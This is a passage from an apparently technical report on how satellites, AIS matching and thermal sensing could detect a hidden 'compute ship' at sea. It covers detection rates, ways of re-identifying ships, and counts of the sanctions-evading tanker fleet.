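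Kpler wants the images partly to tell deliberate spoofing apart from interference with satellite navigation, which shifts the reported positions of many ships at once. The companies have not disclosed the price or when the full service will start.

The daily imagery service will probably concentrate on ports, straits and anchorages, where Kpler's customers have business, rather than cover the whole ocean. Covering just the area that a 15-knot ship can reach in a day would take about 390 SPOT images of 60 by 60 kilometres. The service could detect a compute ship that stays near a busy coast or returns to one, but not one that stops in the middle of the Pacific, unless another method has already located it.

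### Comparing images aboard the satellite

A satellite normally sends its images to the ground for analysis, which can take hours or days. *In-orbit demonstration of object-based change detection applied to the maritime domain* (Castro Traba, Hendrix and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a faster method on CogniSAT-6, a small satellite that can analyse its own images. The satellite finds the ships in an image and stores only their positions and dimensions. When it photographs the same place again, usually two or three days later, it tries to match the ships in the new image with the stored ones.

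The program ignores ships shorter than 60 metres. It gives each possible pair a mismatch score that rises with the distance between the two positions and with the differences in length and width, then chooses the set of pairs with the lowest total score. Because the two images may not line up, it next estimates how far the whole scene has shifted. It keeps only pairs that fit this shift to within 1 kilometre and agree in size to within 20%. The satellite then reports the ships that have no partner, since these have arrived or left. This report takes a few bytes instead of gigabytes and could cut the delay to minutes.

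The team ran the method in orbit on three pairs of images and on the ground on seven more. In nine of the ten pairs, it found at least 80% of the possible matches, and at least 80% of the matches it made were plausible. Off Dakar, it matched eight of the ten ships that AIS confirmed were in both images, and found the same dark vessel twice, eight days apart.

The "plausible" matches, however, include cases where one ship had left and another of similar size had anchored in the same place. Where the team could check identities against AIS, the share of matches that were the same ship ranged from a third to all. Off Port Said in February 2026, cloud hid most of the ships, and the program found only 9 of 30 true matches. It had found none until the team corrected for an error in the satellite's pointing.

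The satellite would never report a compute ship that stayed at anchor for months, because the ship would match itself in every image. To find it, operators would need to reverse the reporting rule and request a list of ships that have not moved, which needs no new hardware. In a crowded anchorage, the list would also include many ships that had replaced another in the same spot.

### How VIIRS finds lit boats

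The Visible Infrared Imaging Radiometer Suite (VIIRS) is a sensor on three American weather satellites. Its designers made it sensitive enough to see clouds by moonlight, and it can also detect electric lights on boats. Each satellite images the whole Earth every night between about 1 and 4 a.m. local time, according to Skylight's *Night Lights*, and detections reach users after two to three hours. No other free satellite source covers the entire high seas this often.

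Each pixel is 750 metres across, far larger than any ship, so the software looks for isolated points of light instead of shapes. One common method replaces each pixel with the median of the 3-by-3 square around it, which removes single bright points. It then subtracts this smoothed image from the original, leaving only the bright points, and flags those above a threshold. On one moonless night, this method found 590 of the 594 boats that a human analyst had picked out in the same image. The analyst could pick out only boats with visible lights, so the result doesn't show how many other ships were there.

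Many of the lights don't come from ships. Lightning produces a stripe exactly 16 lines wide, because the sensor records 16 lines at a time. Gas flares on oil platforms can be distinguished from lamps because they also glow in the infrared. Charged particles can strike the sensor and leave a bright pixel, especially over the South Atlantic. Software can remove most of these false detections, but moonlit clouds are harder to remove. When the moon is more than 80% illuminated, Skylight discards all detections under cloud, so it misses some real ships around every full moon.

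According to Skylight, a ship's brightness matters more than its size for detection at night. Squid boats are easy to find because they hang powerful lamps over the water to attract their catch. In a comparison with official tracking records of Indonesian fishing vessels from 2014 to 2016, VIIRS detected the types that fish with bright lights on more than 30% of its passes, the types that fish without lights on fewer than 11%, and vessels of any type in transit on no more than about 10%. A crew that keeps its lights low can therefore expect VIIRS to miss even a large ship on most nights.

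The international collision regulations require anchored ships of 100 metres or more to light their decks with their working lights. A compute ship that followed this rule might appear as a faint light in the same place on many nights. If it stayed dark, its absence from the night images would be hard to notice, because VIIRS often misses ordinary merchant ships too.

Elvidge, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *A comprehensive global mapping of offshore lighting*, recorded 50 to 70 lights a night at Singapore's anchorages in 2012, about 100 at the busiest times, and only 10 to 15 in 2023. They suggest that a slowdown in supply chains may have caused the fall, but the tonnage of ships calling at Singapore reached a record that year, so something else probably contributed. Partway through the period, the team widened the zone near land that it excludes, which might be one reason. Ships may also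 have changed their lamps. The long-term maps are more useful than the nightly counts for finding a stationary ship. Fixed lights such as oil platforms stand out on these maps within a month, while whole anchorages can take years to appear.

The number of unmatched lights is also a problem. Global Fishing Watch's *New Techniques Reveal Fishing Vessel Identities in the Dark of Night* counts 31.5 million likely vessel detections between 2017 and 2021, of which just over a fifth matched a ship on AIS. More than two-thirds of the unmatched lights were in East and Southeast Asia. Most of the very bright ones were probably fishing boats, while many of the faint ones may not have been ships at all. Users can be more confident that a light is a ship if they ignore lights with a radiance below 10 nanowatts per square centimetre per steradian, but that filter would also remove the faint deck lights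 of a compute ship. Global Fishing Watch's map now includes Skylight's detections too, and users can filter them by brightness and by whether they match AIS.

### Four kinds of satellite data off North Korea

The best-known example of combining sensors is a study of illegal fishing off North Korea. After the country tested ballistic missiles, United Nations sanctions banned foreign fishing in its waters from September 2017, but South Korea's coast guard kept seeing hundreds of vessels enter them. *Illuminating dark fishing fleets in North Korea* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2020) used AIS, radar, VIIRS and daylight images to find out how many vessels there were and where they came from.

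Most were pair trawlers, which work in twos and pull a net between them. The team bought 22 days of PlanetScope images at 3-metre resolution, covering most of the waters North Korea claims, and trained a neural network to recognise the pairs. Covering these waters for a single day could take 447 images. Once the network had located the fleet, the team ordered SkySat images at 0.72 metres to check that the vessels were pair trawlers. It also checked radar images from three satellites, in which the trawlers appeared as vessels within 535 metres of one another.

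Only a fraction of the trawlers used AIS. The team matched 140 of those that did to vessels in the PlanetScope images, and their AIS tracks led back to Chinese ports. These tracks were the evidence for the fleet's origin, which the images alone could not show.

The other fleets fished with lights and could be told apart by their brightness. A Chinese lighting vessel is 55 to 60 metres long and carries up to 700 bulbs, while a North Korean squid boat is wooden, 10 to 20 metres long, and carries 5 to 20 bulbs.

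| Fleet | Main evidence | Number found |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese pair trawlers | 3 m images, checked with 0.72 m images and radar | At least 796 in 2017 and 588 in 2018 |
| Chinese lighting vessels | VIIRS, radiance above 1,000 | At least 108 in 2017 and 130 in 2018 |
| North Korean squid boats in Russian waters | VIIRS, radiance below 50 | About 3,000 in 2018 |

On 24 October 2017, a radar satellite and VIIRS passed over the area two hours apart. The Chinese pair trawlers appeared only on radar and the wooden North Korean boats only in the night image, so either sensor alone would have missed one of the fleets. The Chinese lighting vessels appeared in both.

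Park and colleagues estimated that the Chinese vessels caught more than 164,000 tonnes of squid over the two years, worth over $440 million. Their estimate of the time the vessels spent fishing was 70% of an independent estimate based on the coast guard's observations for 2017, and 91% for 2018. Some shortfall was to be expected because clouds and gaps in coverage hid some vessels. A follow-up, Global Fishing Watch's *A 2020 Analysis*, found that illegal fishing in these waters then declined.

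A search for one compute ship would lack advantages that Park and colleagues had. They knew which waters to examine, the trawlers moved in a recognisable pattern, and missing a few dozen hardly changed the result, whereas a search for a single ship fails if it misses that ship. Searchers could still order a sharper image after a coarse one showed something, and could use AIS to establish where the ship came from if it had used AIS at some point.

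### How much a compute ship would warm the sea

A compute ship can turn off its lights and transmitters but can't avoid releasing heat. The resulting rise in water temperature is easy to estimate. Suppose the ship lies at anchor in a current and pumps *Q* watts of heat into the sea. The warm water mixes into a plume of width *w* and depth *d*, and the current flows past at speed *u*. Each second, *u* × *w* × *d* cubic metres of water pass through the plume and share the heat. Warming a cubic metre of seawater by 1°C takes about 4 million joules, written *c* below. The temperature therefore rises by

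Δ*T* = *Q* ÷ (*c* × *u* × *w* × *d*)

Teague and colleagues use this formula for data centres on the seabed. A ship with a 50-megawatt cluster gives off about 100 megawatts of heat, half of it from the engines. Perhaps half of the engines' waste heat leaves through the funnel as hot gas, so about 75 megawatts would enter the sea. The estimates here use the full 100 megawatts as an upper limit.

A weak current of 0.2 metres per second carries 100 cubic metres of water each second through a plume 100 metres wide and 5 metres deep. This water warms by 100 million ÷ (4 million × 100), or 0.25°C.

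A plume may be much narrower than 100 metres near the ship, and therefore hotter. But Landsat's heat sensor averages over pixels 100 metres wide, so a narrow, hot plume gives the same reading as a wide, mild one. The formula can therefore use the pixel size as the plume's width. The table gives estimates for the three cluster sizes, including all the engines' waste heat.

| Conditions | Pixel | 10 MW cluster | 50 MW cluster | 150 MW cluster |
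|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheltered water, 0.05 m/s, mixed to 5 m | 100 m | 0.2°C | 1.0°C | 3.0°C |
| Weak current, 0.2 m/s, mixed to 5 m | 100 m | 0.05°C | 0.25°C | 0.75°C |
| Weak current, 0.2 m/s, mixed to 10 m | 100 m | 0.03°C | 0.13°C | 0.38°C |
| Stronger current, 0.5 m/s, mixed to 10 m | 100 m | 0.01°C | 0.05°C | 0.15°C |
| Weak current, 0.2 m/s, mixed to 5 m | 1 km | 0.005°C | 0.025°C | 0.075°C |

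Teague and colleagues put natural variation in sea temperature at 0.3 to 0.5°C, even in the calmer ocean basins. Against that variation, a 50-megawatt ship would stand out in a sheltered bay but not in open water with a current. A 150-megawatt ship might stand out in a weak current. The satellites that measure sea temperature most accurately have pixels roughly a kilometre across, which average the plume with too much surrounding water to detect it in any of these cases.

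The comparison with natural variation is probably somewhat too strict, because the 0.3 to 0.5°C figure describes how a region's temperature changes over time, and neighbouring pixels on the same day usually differ by less. An analyst who already has a ship's position could look for a narrow warm streak that begins there, and might recognise a contrast of 0.1 or 0.2°C. That makes the 50-megawatt ship a borderline case for Landsat in a weak current. A ship also discharges its warm water near the surface, where satellites can measure it, whereas heat from the seabed mixes with the surrounding water as it rises.

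Satellites have detected larger plumes. Teague and colleagues cite a study that followed warm water from South Korea's Younggwang nuclear plant for up to 100 kilometres. But the plant generated about 5,900 megawatts of electricity and released roughly twice that as heat, so its plume carried more than a hundred times as much heat as this ship's.

Clouds also block heat images. Landsat passes over only every eight days and rarely images the open ocean. Free heat images are therefore a reasonable check on a ship or barge near the coast, but they won't find one in mid-ocean.

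### A stationary ship that gives off as much heat as one at full speed

A large container ship at full speed can release as much heat as a 50-megawatt compute ship. If its engine delivers 50 megawatts to the propeller, it burns about 100 megawatts of fuel, and nearly all of that energy ends up as heat in the air or the water. But at 20 knots (about 10 metres per second), the ship spreads this heat along its route. If the plume is 100 metres wide and 5 metres deep, it warms by only 0.005°C.

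An ordinary merchant ship at anchor releases only about 2 megawatts of heat, which in a current of 0.2 metres per second also warms the water by just 0.005°C. The compute ship's 0.25°C is about 50 times as much as either, so in principle it should stand out clearly from the other ships in an anchorage.

The sensor needs a fine enough resolution to detect the contrast close to the ship. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite run by the British company SatVu, takes heat images by day and night with a resolution of 3.5 metres. Near the outlet, the plume might be only 20 metres wide and 2 metres deep. For a plume that size, the formula gives a rise of about 3°C across six HotSat-2 pixels.

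Teague and colleagues point out that HotSat-2 can't measure absolute sea temperature. That requires two channels at longer wavelengths, near 11 and 12 micrometres, to correct for water vapour in the air, and HotSat-2 records only from about 3.7 to 5 micrometres. This is a serious limit for mapping the ocean, but it matters less here because an analyst only needs to see that the water beside a ship is warmer than the water around it. Whether a 3°C difference would show reliably depends on the camera's sensitivity and the weather, and it would be worth testing on a powership of known output.

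A drifting ship might be easier to detect than an anchored one. The speed in the formula is the water's speed relative to the ship, and a ship drifting with the current stays in much the same water. Wind usually pushes it a little faster than the current, but on a calm day the heat could build up around it. Free satellite images are unlikely to cover the ship at that moment, so someone would have to suspect it already and order an image.

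Other vessels also release a lot of heat without moving, including powerships, oil production vessels, drilling ships that hold position with thrusters, and cruise ships at anchor. Most are easy to recognise in a daylight image, and their owners can usually say what they are doing. A warm plume beside what looks like an idle bulk carrier is much harder to explain.

### Exhaust outlets in heat images

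The funnel may be easier to detect than the water. Exhaust gas leaves a large marine engine at around 300°C and heats the end of the pipe. At the wavelengths HotSat-2 records, a surface at 300°C gives off roughly 250 times as much radiation as the sea at 15°C. Three engines might have exhaust pipes each 1.4 metres across, with a combined opening of about 4.6 square metres, while a HotSat pixel covers about 12 square metres. If hot metal filled a tenth of a pixel, that pixel would be about 25 times as bright as the sea.

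So the exhausts of a 50-megawatt compute ship should show clearly at this resolution, at least on a cloudless night, when reflected sunlight doesn't confuse the image. This is an estimate from physics rather than a test result. The same outlets would fill only about one part in 2,000 of a 100-by-100-metre Landsat pixel, too little to show up.

Other ships also have hot exhausts. A ship under way has a large one, but it leaves a wake. A ship at anchor normally runs one small generator, whose exhaust pipe might be 40 centimetres across, less than a thirtieth of the combined area of the compute ship's exhaust openings. Several large, hot outlets on a ship with no wake would therefore be unusual, especially if they were seen again a week later. Ports and shipyards could tell an investigator whether the ship had an ordinary reason to run its engines, such as unloading cargo with its own pumps.

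Some ships would not show this sign. Many that burn heavy fuel oil wash the sulphur out of their exhaust with seawater, which cools the gas and makes the outlets much fainter in heat images. A nuclear ship has no hot exhaust, although it releases more heat into the water. A ship that takes its electricity from a powership alongside would have cool funnels, and the powership's hot funnels would look normal.

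## Matching detections to known ships over repeated passes

An analyst identifies a ship in a satellite image by looking for a broadcasting ship that could have been at that spot when the image was taken. If no known ship matches, the detection goes on a list of unexplained ships, most of which are innocent.

Software does nearly all of the matching. In one week of April 2025, Skylight's detectors reported about 245,000 vessels, according to Beukema and colleagues. Global Fishing Watch's *A Radar-Illuminated Ocean Reveals Dark Fleets* counts almost nine million detections in the Sentinel-1 images from 2021.

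### How the matching score works

AIS messages rarely arrive at the exact moment of the image. If a ship sent its last message 40 minutes earlier, it may have turned or slowed down since. Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues (2022), in *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar*, used a year of AIS data, about 10 billion positions, to map where a ship is likely to be some time before or after a message. For example, they took every tug that had been moving at 10 knots and recorded where it was ten minutes later, compared with where a straight course would have taken it. They made 1,296 of these probability maps, one for each combination of six ship types, six speeds and 36 time intervals reaching about seven and a half hours before or after a message.

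Most ships send messages both before and after the image, so the method combines two maps. It normally multiplies them, which leaves only the places that fit both. If the nearest message came within ten minutes of the image, the method takes a weighted average instead, because the two maps are often almost the same and multiplying them would count the same evidence twice.

Paolo and colleagues used these maps to score every possible pair of a ship and a radar detection:

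score = p × L_detect × L_match

- p is the probability, per square kilometre, that the ship was at the point of the detection.
- L_detect is the chance that the radar would have detected the ship at all. It is the recall for a ship of that length and distance from its neighbours, multiplied by L_inside, the chance that the ship was inside the image.
- L_match measures how well the ship's length in the AIS data agrees with its length on radar. The team derived it from 2.8 million near-certain matches, which showed how far radar lengths usually stray from the true ones.

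The program accepts the pair with the highest score, removes that ship and that detection, and repeats. It rejects pairs that score below a threshold. To set the threshold, the team estimated how many broadcasting ships the radar should have detected across all the images by adding up recall × L_inside for every ship. The total was 17 million, so they chose a threshold of 7.4 × 10⁻⁶, which produced that many matches.

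The article as first printed had L_match in this sum. *Author Correction* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) replaced it with L_inside, which makes sense because the sum runs over ships, whereas L_match exists only for a pair. The score itself is unchanged. Setting the threshold this way makes the total number of matches about right, but individual matches can still be wrong, since a false match and a missed match elsewhere cancel out in the total.

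### Two ships and two detections

Suppose a 180-metre tanker and an 80-metre coaster follow the same shipping lane, with the coaster 4 kilometres ahead. Both slow down after their last AIS messages, so they are behind their expected positions when the satellite passes. The radar shows a 165-metre object 2 kilometres behind the tanker's expected position and a 90-metre object 1 kilometre ahead of that position. The values below are invented but plausible.

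| Possible pair | Distance from expected position | p | L_detect | L_match | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanker and long object | 2 km | 0.024 | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.0068 |
| Tanker and short object | 1 km | 0.035 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.0003 |
| Coaster and long object | 6 km | 0.0004 | 0.95 | 0.001 | 0.0000004 |
| Coaster and short object | 3 km | 0.013 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.0031 |

The program correctly matches the tanker to the long object and then the coaster to the short one. If it had used position alone, it would have matched the tanker to the short object first, because they are the closest pair. That would have left the coaster with an object 6 kilometres away and twice its length.

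Skylight's system uses only distance, but it avoids this mistake by choosing the set of pairs with the shortest total distance. The correct pairs add up to 5 kilometres and the wrong ones to 7. This works when both ships are off from their expected positions in the same direction. If the coaster had stopped and the tanker had overtaken it, the system could swap their names, and only the ships' lengths would reveal the error.

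A system that pairs everything it can also needs a limit on distance, or it may give a dark ship the name of any broadcasting ship left over. Paolo and colleagues' method prevents this by rejecting pairs that score below 7.4 × 10⁻⁶. The coaster and the long object score well below that, so the program would reject the pair even if nothing else remained.

Neither method can catch every false match. If the radar missed the coaster and a dark ship of similar length was nearby, the dark ship would get the coaster's name. A later image would probably show both ships.

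### Ships that neither AIS nor radar saw

Some ships appear in neither record, because they aren't broadcasting and the radar misses them. Kroodsma and colleagues estimated their number in two tuna fishing areas, north of Madagascar and in the central Pacific, using 24 images that the Canadian satellite RADARSAT-2 took between August 2019 and January 2020. They first had to remove fishing gear from the AIS data. Crews attach AIS beacons to their fishing lines to find the lines again, and these beacons outnumbered the ships by more than four to one.

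The radar detected 493 vessels, of which 391 matched ships on AIS and 102 did not. It also missed about a quarter of the ships that were broadcasting, nearly all of them shorter than 60 metres. From these misses, the team estimated that the radar detects about 20% of 20-metre vessels and more than 90% of 60-metre ones.

The radar therefore detected roughly 40% of 30-metre vessels, so each unmatched detection of that length represents about two and a half real vessels. The team applied this reasoning to every length and allowed for errors in the radar's length estimates. North of Madagascar, they estimated 172 silent vessels, give or take 30, of which the radar had detected 88, or about half. In the Pacific, they estimated 19 silent vessels, and the radar had detected 14. When the team tested the method on broadcasting ships, whose number they knew, its estimates were off by 9% on average.

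The correction is small for large ships. The radar detected 42 of the 46 ships longer than 62 metres, or 91%, which is close to the recall in Paolo and colleagues' survey. Manual checks showed that the other four were almost certainly inside the images, so even a large ship can occasionally go undetected in a single image.

Kroodsma and colleagues also explain that a program should accept a match only if the named ship is more likely to be at that point than a silent ship or a false detection. Matches therefore need stronger evidence in areas with more silent ships. The density of unmatched detections was about 0.27 per 10,000 square kilometres north of Madagascar and 0.07 in the Pacific. With ships this far apart, matching was fairly easy, and only nine likely matches, about 2%, were ambiguous.

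### False detections in the open ocean

False detections also go on the list of unexplained ships. Their number is hard to measure because nobody has a record of where ships are absent. Paolo and colleagues estimated an upper limit from 150 million square kilometres of images. They chose waters more than 20 kilometres from shore with very little AIS traffic, belonging to countries where most ships broadcast. They found 5.4 unmatched detections per 10,000 square kilometres there. Many of these were probably real ships, so the true rate of false detections should be lower.

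At that upper limit, one radar sweep of the whole ocean would produce about 194,000 false detections. The real number is probably far smaller. Paolo and colleagues write that the limit corresponds to about 2% of their detections, but their survey found about 12 vessels per 10,000 square kilometres, and 2% of that is only about 0.2, well below the limit. Kroodsma and colleagues, using coarser images, found a density near or below 0.3 for all unmatched detections, real and false. At a rate of 0.2, a sweep of the ocean would produce about 7,000 false detections.

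Analysts can rule out many false detections with a second image, because those caused by waves seldom recur in the same place. They can also look at the image themselves. The maritime monitoring company Starboard displays the full radar image on its map for this purpose. In its example from a port, the image also shows vessels that the detection program missed.

### A ship lost for six days

The probability maps extend only seven and a half hours from an AIS message. If a ship has been silent longer, searchers know only that it is within some distance of its last reported position, and that distance grows with time. In the six days between Sentinel-1 passes, a ship moving at 15 knots can travel about 4,000 kilometres, so the search area is a circle of about 50 million square kilometres before land is excluded. At the densities Kroodsma and colleagues measured, a circle of open ocean this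 size would contain 350 to 1,400 unmatched detections.

The ship's heading can narrow the search over a few hours. *HARBOR* (Dantas, Silva Filho and colleagues, 2026) estimates the heading from a single radar image. The program reduces the ship's outline to a line and takes the brighter end as the stern, because the wake reflects radar strongly. It then draws a cone of likely positions ahead of the ship, using typical speeds for vessels of that size. A cone 40 degrees wide covers a ninth of the circle that would have to be searched if the heading were unknown.

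But if the program confuses bow and stern, the cone points the wrong way. The program marks a heading as doubtful when the two ends differ in brightness by less than 10%. The team demonstrated the method on one scene off southern Brazil. A ship has plenty of time to change course over six days, so the heading would help very little.

### The chance of a detection over six months

A compute ship may have to stay at sea for months, which gives satellites many chances to detect it. Suppose they image a random share *c* of the ocean each day and detect a share *r* of the ships in those images. The chance of detecting a particular ship at least once in *n* days is then

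1 − (1 − *c* × *r*)^*n*

At 1% coverage and 95% recall, the chance of detecting the ship on any one day is 0.95%. The chance of missing the ship every day for 180 days is 0.9905^180, or about 18%, so there is an 82% chance of at least one detection. The last column of the table gives the chance of two or more detections, because a single detection doesn't show whether a ship has stayed in one place.

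| Share of the ocean imaged each day | At least one detection, 70% recall | At least one detection, 95% recall | At least two detections, 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 12% | 16% | 1% |
| 0.5% | 47% | 58% | 21% |
| 1% | 72% | 82% | 51% |
| 2% | 92% | 97% | 86% |
| 5% | 99.8% | More than 99.9% | 99.8% |

Increasing coverage helps much more than improving the detection program. At 1% coverage, a perfect program would raise the chance of at least one detection only from 82% to 84%, while doubling the coverage would raise it to 97%. The two factors have equal weight in the formula, but recall for large ships is already close to its maximum, while coverage of the open ocean is very low.

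Kroodsma and colleagues calculated that 70 well-placed RADARSAT-2 images a week could capture half of the world's longline fishing. Those images would cover about 0.5% of the ocean a day. If ESA used its two radar satellites for nothing else, it could cover about a quarter of the ocean a day, and the chance of detecting the ship would reach 93% within ten days.

All these figures assume that the satellites image a new random area every day, which they don't. Suppose they image the same 6% of the ocean every six days, which also averages 1% a day. Over six months, a stationary ship inside this area will appear in 30 images, and the program will almost certainly detect it, but a stationary ship outside it will appear in none. The chance of detecting a stationary ship at a random place in the ocean in that time is therefore about 6%, not 82%.

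A detector can miss the same ship repeatedly, even outside crowded anchorages. Skylight's radar detector compares each new image with earlier ones of the same place, and it learned in training that objects present in every image are unlikely to be vessels. This reduces false alarms from platforms and islands, but it could also make the detector miss a ship that has not moved for months. Searchers can reduce repeated misses by choosing some search areas at random and by also running a detector that does not use earlier images.

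### How many innocent ships remain

An innocent ship can go unmatched because of legal exemptions, poor reception or, according to Global Fishing Watch, restricted access to AIS data. The share of untracked ships varies greatly by type. *High-Resolution Mapping of Port Dynamics from Open-Access AIS Data in Tokyo Bay* (2026) estimates that 87% of the bay's fishing vessels are untracked, compared with 9% of other vessels.

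The radar survey of coastal waters found about 30,000 untracked vessels at any moment. The table starts from that number and shows how three filters might shorten the list in a search for a 180-metre compute ship that stays in one place. The share of vessels that passes each filter is an assumption.

| Filter | Share that passes | Ships left |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 30,000 |
| At least 135 m long on radar | 3% | 900 |
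| In the same place in two images six days apart | 20% | 180 |
| Outside known anchorages and waters with poor AIS reception | 10% | 18 |

The length limit is well below 180 metres because the survey's length estimates were typically off by 22 metres. Few fishing vessels are that long. emLab, a research group at the University of California, Santa Barbara, found in *Dark fleet emissions model* that unmatched fishing vessels have much the same range of lengths as those that broadcast. The location filter can also remove many ships without excluding much sea. Paolo and colleagues divided their study area into squares about 11 kilometres wide and found half of all vessel activity in less than 3% of them.

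If each of the three shares were wrong by a factor of two in the same direction, the final number would be about 2 or about 140 instead of 18. Even 140 is few enough for searchers to order a sharp image of every ship. But each filter can remove the compute ship. If each has a 90% chance of keeping it, the chance that it passes all three is only 73%. The location filter is the most likely to remove it, because a compute ship might well be in an anchorage.

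Nearly all of the 18 ships on the list would be innocent. If there is a 10% chance that a compute ship is in these waters, the expected number of compute ships on the list is 0.07, and each listed ship has about a 0.4% chance of being one. At those odds, an inspector could justify ordering an image of a listed ship, but not accusing its owner.

The open ocean has fewer innocent ships to rule out. Paolo and colleagues found three-quarters of non-fishing activity in water less than 200 metres deep, which covers only 7% of the ocean. The silent vessels north of Madagascar were almost all shorter than 60 metres. If 1% of the unmatched detections in the six-day circle were as long as a compute ship, searchers would have between 4 and 14 candidates before checking which ones were moving. A large, silent ship that stays in deep water for weeks would therefore be very unusual, but searchers could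 notice it only if a satellite imaged it.

### Linking sightings that are weeks apart

Searchers can link two sightings of a stationary ship by its position. Suppose they detect a long, silent ship in the open ocean and find one within 10 kilometres of the same point three weeks later. The chance that an unrelated ship of this kind would be there is about 1 in 11,000, using the higher density north of Madagascar and assuming again that 1% of unmatched detections are this long. The second detection is almost certainly the same ship, unless another came to replace it.

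Position is much less useful in an anchorage, because another ship of similar size may have taken the same spot. Castro Traba and colleagues' program often confused such ships, and they plan to compare the ships' appearance as well.

A ship that moves between sightings has to be recognised by its appearance. Neural networks can do this by turning each image into a list of numbers, so that two images of the same ship get similar lists. The network can then rank the ships in an archive by their similarity to the one in a new image. For *Cross-modal Ship Re-Identification via Optical and SAR Imagery*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) built a test collection of 1,832 ship images, with a resolution of 0.75 metres for optical images and 1 metre for radar. They also gave their network each ship's measured length and width, because resizing the images had removed differences in size.

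*SDF-Net* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) improved on earlier results by making the network rely more on hull shape, which looks similar in both sensors' images, and less on brightness, which differs. The network ranked the right ship first in 69.9% of searches that mixed both kinds of image.

| Search | Right ship ranked first | Right ship in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Both kinds of image together | 69.9% | 88.1% |
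| From an optical image to radar images | 35.4% | 86.2% |
| From a radar image to optical images | 38.8% | 76.1% |

When the two sightings come from different sensors, the first result is usually wrong, but a person could check the top ten results. A real search would be harder, because the archive in this test contained only about 250 ships. Most of them were anchored in ports or waiting at canals. The images of each ship were taken between a few minutes and a few days apart, so the test didn't measure how well the network would recognise a ship after several weeks, when it might have different cargo on deck or sit higher in the water.

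Small peculiarities in a ship's AIS radio signal can help identify it even if it broadcasts a false identity, but only while its AIS is on. *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026) tested whether receivers could recognise transmitters at least ten days after first recording them. The system raised an alarm in 17 of 24 trials with unknown ships, after a median of 30 transmissions, and in none of the 24 trials with ships it had on record. A few unknown ships had signals so similar to those of recorded ships that the system could barely tell them apart, and the similarity persisted across test periods.

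Searchers can identify the ship behind a series of linked sightings by elimination, because the right ship must have been unaccounted for at the time of every sighting. Suppose 5,000 merchant ships are of about the right length, and at any moment 2% of them have been silent on AIS long enough to have reached the place of the sighting. The first sighting leaves 100 candidates. A second, several weeks later, would leave two if gaps in AIS were independent, but the real list would be longer because some ships lie idle for months with their AIS off. Port records and images of these idle ships at their moorings can rule out many of them.

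### How far researchers have tested combined systems

Several systems published in 2026 are meant to perform these steps together. *Dark VesselNet* (Sharma, 2026) combines radar, optical images and AIS tracks in one program that estimates how likely a detection is to be a dark vessel. So far, Sharma has tested the software components, checking for example whether the radar filter reduces noise and whether the program calculates distances correctly. There are no results yet on real dark vessels.

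Under the design, every alert should list the images used, the AIS ships considered and their distances from the detection, and should mark any ambiguous match as such. This would be useful to inspectors, and parties to an AI agreement could use it to check one another's findings.

Paltrinieri and colleagues' tonnage-estimation system achieved an F1 score of 0.80 for finding ships in real radar images with 10-metre pixels. Grimm and colleagues have tested their matching method only with simulated radio detections.

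The matching methods of Kroodsma, Paolo and their colleagues have been tested much more on real ships, although they combine only radar and AIS. Their main source of uncertainty is the time between an AIS message and the image, and putting AIS receivers on the imaging satellites could shorten that gap. Castro Traba and colleagues point out that such a receiver could also help expose false identities, because the satellite could compare a ship's measured size with the identity the ship is broadcasting at that moment.

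## What sanctions-evading tankers show about staying hidden

Nobody has yet had to search for a compute ship, so the best evidence on how long a large ship can avoid identification comes from the "shadow fleet", which investigators have followed for years. These tankers move sanctioned oil with concealed ownership, doubtful insurance or false tracking data. Most of them keep trading even though governments know exactly which ships they are, so their continued trading does not show that they have stayed hidden.

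### What makes a tanker part of the shadow fleet

In December 2023, IMO's member states adopted *Resolution A.1192(33)*, which defines the "dark fleet" or "shadow fleet" as ships that operate illegally to get around sanctions, escape safety or environmental rules, avoid insurance costs or commit other offences. The signs it lists include having inadequate liability insurance, avoiding inspections, and deliberately trying to avoid detection, for example by switching off AIS or LRIT or concealing the ship's identity.

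Switching off AIS counts as evasion only if no legitimate safety or security concern justifies it, so an AIS gap alone does not prove evasion. Shipping organisations had made this point at an IMO committee earlier that year, according to IBIA's *"Dark fleet" STS transfers discussed at IMO*. Piracy is one such concern, because pirates have used AIS signals to find tankers.

War gives crews another reason to turn off AIS. In *Dark Transits in Hormuz*, Raghu Sharma (2026) discusses tankers that cross the Strait of Hormuz without it. He thinks the main question is whether an owner can later prove that the motive was security and not concealment.

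Iran objected that the resolution's terms lacked a precise definition, as Saul (2023) reported in *IMO Adopts Tougher Resolution to Tackle 'Shadow' Tanker Fleet*. Iran had its own oil exports to protect, but the objection has some merit. The definition depends on a ship's purpose, which satellite images can't show, so analysts have to rely on things they can check, such as the ship's age, insurance and past cargoes.

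### Why counts of the fleet differ

Estimates of the shadow fleet's size range from under a hundred ships to almost 1,500, mostly because analysts count different things. The KSE Institute, a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, counts the shadow tankers that carry Russian oil in a given month. Its figures here come from its 2025 report and its *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026). *Activity of the rf's «Shadow Fleet»* (2025), by the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine, also gives a monthly figure, but only for what the service considers the core of the fleet.

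A ship stays on the EU's sanctions list until the EU removes it, even if it no longer carries Russian oil. *Под санкции ЕС против России попало еще 41 судно* (Tyulyubaeva, 2026) takes its total of listed ships from the Council of the EU's announcement. *CIL Guide to Tracking Ships in the Dark Fleet* (Woon and Ong, 2025) includes tankers that serve Iran and Venezuela. The widest count is from *Marine vessels* (War & Sanctions), a Ukrainian military intelligence database that also covers ships carrying weapons or stolen Ukrainian goods.

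| Source | What it counts | Date | Ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine | Core shadow tankers leaving Russian ports | November 2025 | 92 |
| KSE Institute | Shadow tankers carrying Russian oil | November 2025 | 173 |
| KSE Institute | Shadow tankers carrying Russian oil | October 2026 | 184 |
| Council of the EU | Ships on its sanctions list | July 2026 | 673 |
| Woon and Ong | Shadow fleet worldwide | February 2025 | 600–1,400 |
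| War & Sanctions | Vessels of all kinds | October 2026 | 1,488 |

The first two rows cover the same month, but one figure is nearly twice the other. The Ukrainian service counted only 123 oil tankers of any kind leaving Russian ports, so the two sources must also differ in which voyages they include. KSE Institute's figure includes ship-to-ship transfers, which may explain part of the gap.

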